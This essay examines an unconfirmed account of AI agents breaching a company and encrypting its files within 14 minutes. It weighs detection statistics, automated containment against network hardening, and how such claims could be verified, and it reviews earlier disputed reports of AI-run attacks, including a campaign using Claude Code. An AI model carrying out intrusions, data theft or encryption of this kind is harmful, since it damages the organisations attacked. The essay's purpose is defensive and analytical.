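It is a little strange that a company could lose its "entire file system" and not notice for four and a half hours. The most likely explanation is the time of day. If the attack came at three in the morning, the staff would have found it at half past seven. Programs can also keep running for a while on data already in memory and fail only when they need a file or restart, which would fit the errors and restarts that Bureau of AI describes. Alternatively, the encryption may have been less extensive, or taken longer, than the account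 suggests.

Attackers prefer the night. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, which it defines as 8 am to 6 pm from Monday to Friday. Attacks launched at random times would fall outside those hours about 70% of the time. The preference is clearer in the start times of attacks of all kinds. Between 11 pm and 3 am, 37% of them began, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

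The client's staff at least found the attack themselves. Victims did so in 41% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, heard from the attackers first in 44%, and were warned by an outsider, such as the police or a security firm, in 15%. In ExtraHop's survey, only 14% of organisations learned of the attack from a ransom demand. Mandiant's figure may be higher because its clients are companies that needed outside investigators, so they probably include more of the bad cases.

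The client doesn't seem to have been slow to notice the attack by ordinary standards, at least if nobody was on duty. But nearly all the figures describe attacks from 2025, when AI agents played little part. If ransomware attacks get much shorter, their detection times will fall even if defenders get no better at noticing intruders, because the encryption will reveal the attack sooner.

### What a faster team could have done

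Few companies can respond to an alert in close to 15 minutes. Suppose a very good team can, taking five minutes to check the alert, five to decide what to do and five to do it. Even if the alert comes in the first second of the attack, the team finishes at minute 15, one minute after the encryption. If an AI system did the checking instantly, the team would need ten minutes and could stop the attack only if the alert came within the first four.

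A team that noticed the attack at minute 15 would have been too late to stop the data theft and encryption. Only prevention or automatic containment could have done that. But the team could still have locked the stolen accounts, looked for back doors, protected any surviving backups and started restoring systems four hours sooner. The attackers may also have had access throughout those four hours, and Kennedy has not said whether they used it.

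Automatic containment could have saved most of the files even if it had started late. At the 500 megabytes per second assumed earlier, ransomware on one server would encrypt only 5 gigabytes in its first ten seconds, so a program that recognised the mass changes to files and disconnected the server then would have saved nearly all of them. It would not have prevented the theft, which happened before the encryption.

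All this assumes that there was nothing to notice before the 14 minutes began. Kennedy's account doesn't rule out that the agents had been exploring the network for days before that. If they had, an alert team would have had plenty of time to notice them, and the client's failure to do so would look much worse.

In most ransomware attacks, people do have time. In Sophos's survey of ransomware victims, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, as did 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

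### The case for automatic response

Unit 42 argues that defenders have to match the speed of AI-driven attacks. After its ten-hour ransomware case, it recommended automated playbooks, sets of actions that software carries out as soon as certain conditions are met. The playbooks would revoke credentials, end open sessions, freeze the systems that release new software and isolate cloud accounts, all at once. Doing this simultaneously makes sense because an intruder who loses one account can otherwise carry on with another.

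The playbook needs a trigger, and Unit 42 suggests watching for bursts of requests, several logins in parallel and quick changes between refused and accepted requests. More than 30 types of agents working on one application would probably have produced some of these signs. But automated probes hit every public server all day, so a playbook triggered by any burst of them would run constantly. The trigger would have to be suspicious behaviour by a logged-in account.

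Google Cloud (2026) goes further and says that checking alerts at human speed is obsolete. It bases this on Mandiant's finding that when one criminal group breaks in on behalf of another, the median time until the second group has access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The 22 seconds measure how soon the second group can get in, which doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Mandiant itself writes that such groups then use the access "on their own timeline", and by Huntress' figures, the ransom demand typically comes many hours later. An analyst who checks the first alert within an hour would still be fast enough against most of these gangs, though not against the one in Kennedy's account.

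The companies that recommend automatic response generally sell security products or services, as Unit 42 and Google Cloud do, and Kennedy has the same kind of commercial interest through NightBeacon. In *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026), the chief executive of Miggo says companies that can't install a patch within an hour should block the attack another way, which is what Miggo's product does. The product starts from known flaws, so it might not have helped against an unreported mistake in one company's application.

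### Hutchins's reply

Hutchins thinks all this solves the wrong problem. Companies already lose to human attackers, he argues, because their networks are badly secured and they rely on the SOC instead of fixing them. Some buy monitoring mainly to satisfy their insurers. Faster AI monitoring also doesn't speed up repair, which is the slow step. If repair takes 30 minutes and the average intruder breaks out in 29, a human attacker can break out before the repair is finished, even if an AI checks alerts in milliseconds.

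He would start by limiting what an intruder can do after getting in. Windows can keep stored logins where an intruder can't read them and give each computer a different administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open every machine. Most employees' computers don't need to connect to each other, and administrators shouldn't use their most powerful accounts to log in to ordinary machines. These measures don't require AI, and they work equally well against slow and fast attackers.

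Unit 42's own case provides some evidence for him. The agents tried to plant back doors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but existing protections against unauthorised changes blocked them. This is the only time the report describes a defence stopping the agents, and that defence was preventive.

Sophos, which sells monitoring, also concludes that preventing attacks is better than detecting them. Its monitoring customers detected attacks in two days, compared with five for its incident response clients, but that may be partly because companies that pay for monitoring are better run in other ways.

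The weak point in Hutchins's argument is that companies have heard this advice for years. He admits that executives see hardening as slow, expensive and disruptive, and many will continue to. A company that won't rebuild its network this year may still benefit from a playbook it can switch on next week.

It is also unclear how much his measures would have helped Kennedy's client. Many of them stop an intruder from moving from an employee's computer to the rest of a Windows network. The attackers in Kennedy's account came in through an application, and if they had an administrator's password, they may not have needed to steal another.

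### Automatic shutdowns can cause outages

The title of Hutchins's essay tells companies to stop fighting AI with AI, but he also wants automatic containment, so the two sides are closer than the title suggests. Some alerts, such as those for attempts to copy passwords from a computer's memory, are rarely wrong, and he thinks they should immediately disconnect the computer and lock the account. Most security software for individual computers can already do this. He writes that a company can reconnect a computer afterwards but can't undo a ransomware attack on its network.

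That is convincing for one employee's laptop, where a false alert means somebody loses half an hour. It is less convincing for the server that handles all of a company's orders, because disconnecting it by mistake causes the same kind of outage that alerted Kennedy's client. Unit 42's playbook freezes and isolates many systems at once, so running it by mistake could do more damage. An attacker who knew what triggered it might also set it off on purpose.

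A company can limit the risk by letting software isolate individual computers and accounts while people decide whether to isolate central systems. But ransomware does the most damage on central systems, and 14 minutes is too short to make that decision during an attack. The company would have to decide in advance which systems software may shut down, on what evidence, and how long the business can manage without them. It would then have to test the shutdown at a quiet time.

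### Limited privileges and tested backups

Mandiant, Unit 42 and Hutchins all recommend limiting what each account can do, and nobody in this dispute objects. If the password in Kennedy's case belonged to an ordinary employee, strict limits might have kept the ransomware to a few folders, even if nobody was watching.

Backups are equally uncontroversial, though Hutchins concentrates on stopping attackers before a company needs its backups. In Sophos' survey, 66% of victims whose data was encrypted restored it from backups, up 12 percentage points in a year, and 48% paid the ransom, so some evidently did both. IBM's Steve Wallin says in *AI Turns Familiar Cyberattacks Into a Race Against Time* (Townsend, 2026) that AI-assisted attacks make prevention and recovery more urgent.

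Ransomware gangs now look for backups and delete them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises companies to keep backups that nobody can alter, and to keep them separate from the system that manages the network's accounts, so that a stolen administrator's password doesn't open both. It also advises companies to practise restoring from them regularly. No published account says whether Kennedy's client had backups that survived. If it did, the harm may be limited to a few days of disruption and whatever the attackers do with the stolen data.

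## What supports the account and what would confirm it

Both the 14 minutes and the four and a half hours rest on what Kennedy said on television one evening. As of 5 December 2026, neither he nor the company appears to have publicly confirmed, corrected or added to the account. Kennedy has not named the company, nor has it identified itself.

### From one interview to a register entry

The public record of the attack consists of Kennedy's statement and reports that repeat it. CNN broadcast an interview with him on the Thursday evening, International Business Times UK wrote it up the next morning, and Bureau of AI added the case to its register a week later, based only on that article. Nothing published suggests that any of the three spoke to the client or saw its systems.

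The register lists eight facts about the case, each with a quotation from a single article. One of these facts is that nobody has independently verified the account. The register's cases come from news feeds and the GDELT Project, a database of news coverage, and an automatic check compares its summaries with the sources. This check can catch a misquotation but not a mistake by Kennedy.

The register's severity grade describes how bad the attack was if it happened as Kennedy said. Bureau of AI gives four out of five for real harm to one organisation, exposed data or a failure of containment. The grade doesn't measure how likely Kennedy's account is to be true, but a reader who sees "serious, 4/5" next to the headline could easily assume that somebody has looked into the case.

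CNN, the article and the register all rely on Kennedy's account, so they count as one source. Multiple reports strengthen a claim when the people behind them have examined the evidence independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If Kennedy's team misread a log and the attack really took 40 minutes, reports based on his account would still give the time as 14 minutes.

### The reception

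The phrase "living on borrowed time", which did a lot to spread the story, evidently came from Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for the *New York Times*. International Business Times UK put it at the start of a headline in which a journalist "warns after" AI agents breach a company, and a reader could take that as a second expert vouching for the breach. Perlroth seems to have taken Kennedy's account seriously, but she doesn't appear to have reported any evidence of her own about the client. Her remark is a judgement about how exposed companies are, and one can agree with it whether or not the 14-minute figure is right.

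Her opinion carried unusual weight that week. A long thread she posted that Tuesday about the outages drew more than a million views and praise from journalists at Fox News and CNN, according to Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026). She argued that AI had tripled the rate at which people find software flaws, that attackers now exploit a flaw on average seven days before a fix exists, and that the resulting rush to patch was breaking things. She added, "I don't want to get out over my skis here."

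Later reports supported Perlroth's caution. The same night, she pointed to a news report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same thing. A day later, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reported that federal officials and lawmakers blamed the rush to patch, not cyberattacks. Perlroth had therefore earned some trust on the outages by the time she appeared with Kennedy, but being right about hurried patches is little evidence that AI agents broke into a particular company.

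Many viewers probably half expected a story like Kennedy's. PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026), broadcast the following evening, described growing concern that attacks were coming soon. People tend to check a story less than they should when it confirms what they already fear.

The retellings included a warning that the account was unverified, which International Business Times UK placed directly under its headline. Paul Walsh also asked for the name of the product and the technical evidence. Nobody appears to have published a specific reason to think the account is false, though it would be hard to find one without access to the client.

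The best outside support for Kennedy's account is *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026). It reported that Greg Davison had spent the previous weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the incident response firms he phoned for help were fully booked. The article went online at 10:46 am New York time on 19 November, about eight hours before the broadcast, so Kennedy's interview can't have influenced it. It makes it more plausible that a company would call Kennedy about such an attack that morning. But it doesn't describe his client, and "AI-enabled" also covers attacks much milder than the one he described.

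### Kennedy as a witness

If the account is wrong, the least likely reason is that Kennedy made it up. The client, which had agreed to let him describe the attack, would know, and so would the people working on the case with him. He runs one security company and founded another, so he would have a lot to lose if any of them said so. He had also come on the programme to talk about the FAA outage, so the appearance doesn't seem to have been arranged to publicise the client's breach.

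Kennedy's experience also gives the account some support. He has investigated and carried out break-ins for many years, and unlike his critics, he had access to the client. Some of what he said was also less dramatic than it could have been. He said the flaw was in one company's application, whereas someone trying to frighten an audience might have said that AI had defeated two-factor authentication.

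The exact figures are weaker evidence in his favour. Somebody with the records could prove them wrong, so a witness who expects a check has reason to be careful. But exact figures can still be mistaken, and so far nobody outside the investigation can check them.

Honest error on the first day is a much more serious possibility. In February 2024 hackers shut down Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Its parent, UnitedHealth, told investors that it suspected attackers linked to a foreign state, but a week later it blamed a criminal ransomware gang. In October 2023 Okta, which sells login systems, said that intruders had reached files belonging to about 1% of its customers. The following month it said they had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used its customer support system. Both companies were investigating their own systems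 and had strong reasons to be accurate.

Some of Kennedy's details are more likely than others to be revised in this way. The encryption is the most certain, since an investigator can see within minutes of arriving that files are unreadable. The four and a half hours are also fairly certain, because the staff know when the outage began and encrypted files usually show when they changed. The "substantial amount of data" is less certain, because working out what left a network usually takes days or weeks of going through logs, and the first estimate is often too low.

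The 14 minutes and the "over 30 different types of agents" made the story famous, but they are among the details most likely to change, because both depend on how Kennedy's team interpreted incomplete traces.

Kennedy's commercial interest gives him little reason to invent a client. The main concern is that it could affect how he interprets ambiguous traces. Because he is building a product to defend against AI attackers, his team will have them in mind when it reads the logs, and could mistake fast parallel probing by a good set of scripts for a swarm. Any specialist, however honest, could make this kind of mistake.

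Kennedy's account is also subject to a selection effect. Hutchins complains on MalwareTech that every attack involving AI makes headlines while the millionth phishing victim isn't news. Kennedy presumably hears about many breaches, and he described the most striking one on television. Even if he got every detail right, his client's case is very weak evidence of what usually happens to companies.

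Kennedy's account lacks a second source, as does JADEPUFFER, the best-documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. The security company Brandefense (2026) points out that JADEPUFFER rests on a single vendor's report that no government agency has confirmed. But Kennedy has given outsiders nothing comparable to check, whereas Sysdig published its reasoning along with captured material, and Unit 42 described the traces it had relied on. Outsiders could then find weak points, such as the Bitcoin address that Sysdig counted as evidence of AI.

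Kennedy's promise to the client explains his silence well enough. Incident response contracts normally require secrecy, and in the United States a law firm often hires the investigators so that their findings stay privileged if customers sue. His silence is therefore not a sign that he has no evidence, but readers can't check whatever evidence he has.

### Earlier claims about AI attacks

Claims that AI has carried out an attack have gone wrong before, in ways that are worth separating.

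In August 2025 the security company ESET found a program on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET named it PromptLock and described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a language model to write its attack code as it ran. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as an experiment and uploaded it while testing. Hutchins notes that nobody had used it in a real attack, though news sites and security companies had discussed it for weeks.

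ESET had said from the start that the program looked like a proof of concept, and it was right about the code. The claim that criminals were involved came from retellings. Kennedy's case, by contrast, apparently has a real victim whose files were encrypted, but there is doubt about how much of the work AI did.

The next example had no such foundation. An April 2025 working paper by a cybersecurity group at MIT's business school and staff of the security company Safe Security examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks and attributed 80% of them to attackers who used AI. That autumn the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper credited almost every major gang with using AI and gave no evidence for it. Its examples included Emotet, malware that was most active before ChatGPT existed. MIT withdrew the paper, but the figure had already circulated for months, largely because of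 the university's name.

The security firm Semperis has a similar number. It polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries and reported that criminals had used AI in the ransomware attacks on 84% of the victims, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. At 44% of the victims, attackers had also exploited the company's own AI systems.

The Semperis figure has a better basis than the withdrawn one because it comes from asking victims. But victims can rarely see what an attacker used, so their answers partly reflect their assumptions. Using AI can also mean asking a chatbot to write a convincing email, so a survey could return 84% in a year when no AI agent had encrypted any files. The figure therefore shouldn't make anyone more confident in Kennedy's account of the attack on his client.

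Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code is the closest precedent and the least clear-cut. Beaumont and other researchers complained that it contained no technical indicators, the addresses and file traces that other defenders use to check their own systems for the same attacker. Some doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often frustrated its paying users.

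One of the most dramatic details in Anthropic's report was also wrong. Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original wording overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more, even though Anthropic ran the model and held the records. Kennedy's most dramatic detail is also about speed, and he had less evidence than Anthropic did.

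The correction didn't change the main finding, and Anthropic stood by it. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked the company's chief executive to testify about the campaign. By January the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) was telling its clients that the report showed how AI speeds up every stage of an attack, and that passage didn't mention any dispute. The claim had become background knowledge within two months, even though the indicators were still missing.

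Anthropic's account still became more believable in 2026, when attacks on South Korean lenders and PaperCut servers showed AI agents doing the kind of work that the sceptics had doubted. The evidence for those attacks came from other companies. The sceptics had been right to ask for more detail but were probably wrong to think the campaign implausible. Kennedy's account will likewise become easier to believe if other investigators document ransomware attacks by AI agents that take a few minutes, though those attacks still won't show what happened to his client.

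Anthropic's report did include failures that made its tool look worse. According to Alston & Bird's summary, the AI sometimes made up data, misidentified credentials and treated public information as sensitive. Real operations produce such failures, and so did every 2026 case that investigators have described closely. Nothing goes wrong for the attackers in Kennedy's account. That is natural in a few minutes of television, but a full report in which more than 30 types of agents made no mistakes would be hard to believe.

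### Where confirmation could come from

Several kinds of document could confirm that the attack took place, but very few would include any information about AI agents or the 14 minutes.

| Source | What it could confirm | What it would probably leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report by TrustedSec | The timeline, the type of flaw, the evidence for AI agents | Whether another investigator would agree |
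| Statement by the company | That it is Kennedy's client, and whether it accepts the account | Technical details |
| Criminals' leak site | That a gang claims the theft, sometimes with samples | Speed, AI agents, how they got in |
| State breach notice | Dates, number of people affected, type of data | Speed, usually the method |
| Filing with the US securities regulator | Date, scope and effect on the business | Speed, usually the method |

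A report by TrustedSec would settle the most if it explained how the firm timed the attack and identified the agents, but it would still come from the same source as the existing account. A second investigator with access to the records, such as one working for the client's insurer, would add more than a longer account from TrustedSec.

The company could easily confirm the account, but it has little reason to. If it came forward, customers would ask what the attackers took, and lawyers would cite the four and a half hours against it.

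Many ransomware gangs run websites where they name victims who refuse to pay and publish some of the stolen files as proof. No entry will appear if the client pays or if the attackers have no such site. An entry would also be hard to recognise, because gangs claim hundreds of victims a month and nothing in Kennedy's account would distinguish his client from the others. Gangs also exaggerate. A name that comes only from criminals or online guesses would not identify the client, and repeating it could hurt a company that had nothing to do with the case.

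State breach notices are more reliable. Every American state requires companies to tell residents when certain personal data about them, such as Social Security numbers, is stolen, and some states publish the notices. Maine's attorney general lists the date of each breach and the date it was discovered. If the two dates matched, that would fit Kennedy's account of an attack discovered within hours, but the list doesn't give times to the minute.

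It is too early to draw conclusions from the absence of a breach notice. New York allows 30 days from discovery, so a company that discovered a breach on 19 November would have until 19 December. If the "substantial amount of data" consisted of designs or contracts, the company may not have to notify anyone. Kennedy hasn't said what the data was or whether the client is American.

### If the client is a listed company

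Companies listed on an American stock exchange have a stricter duty. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing, Form 8-K, within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

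The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the attack or its discovery. Suppose the client is a listed American company that made this decision on Thursday 19 November, the day it called Kennedy. The count would start on Friday and skip the weekend, so the filing would have been due on Wednesday 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving.

A later decision can push the deadline back by several days. A company that decided on the Friday would have had until 27 November, because Thanksgiving doesn't count either. A company that needed until 1 December to understand the damage would have until Monday 7 December. The SEC says companies must decide "without unreasonable delay", which leaves some room for an investigation. The attorney general can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

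No public filing has been linked to Kennedy's account. This would count against the story only if the client were a listed company that had judged the attack material by the end of November, and neither is known. A private company would not have had to make such a filing. Even a large client is more likely to be private, because the United States has roughly 20,000 firms with at least 500 employees and only about 4,000 listed domestic companies. A listed client might also have decided that the attack wasn't material, for example because it had good backups and lost only a day's work.

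Even if an SEC filing exists, it might not help much to confirm the account. The SEC doesn't require technical details that would hinder the repair work, and companies rarely volunteer them. A typical filing would report unauthorised access, encrypted systems and an investigation with outside experts. Many ransomware attacks fit that description, so a matching date would not be enough to identify Kennedy's client.

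### The reporting rule for critical infrastructure

Another American law could apply if the client runs something like a power plant, a hospital or a water system. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in such sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and moved its target to May 2026.

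The timing of the rule makes little difference to anyone hoping to check Kennedy's account, because the reports are confidential and the law exempts them from public records requests. The law requires CISA to publish a quarterly summary, but with the victims' identities removed. If the client did report the attack, it might eventually be counted in an anonymous total there.
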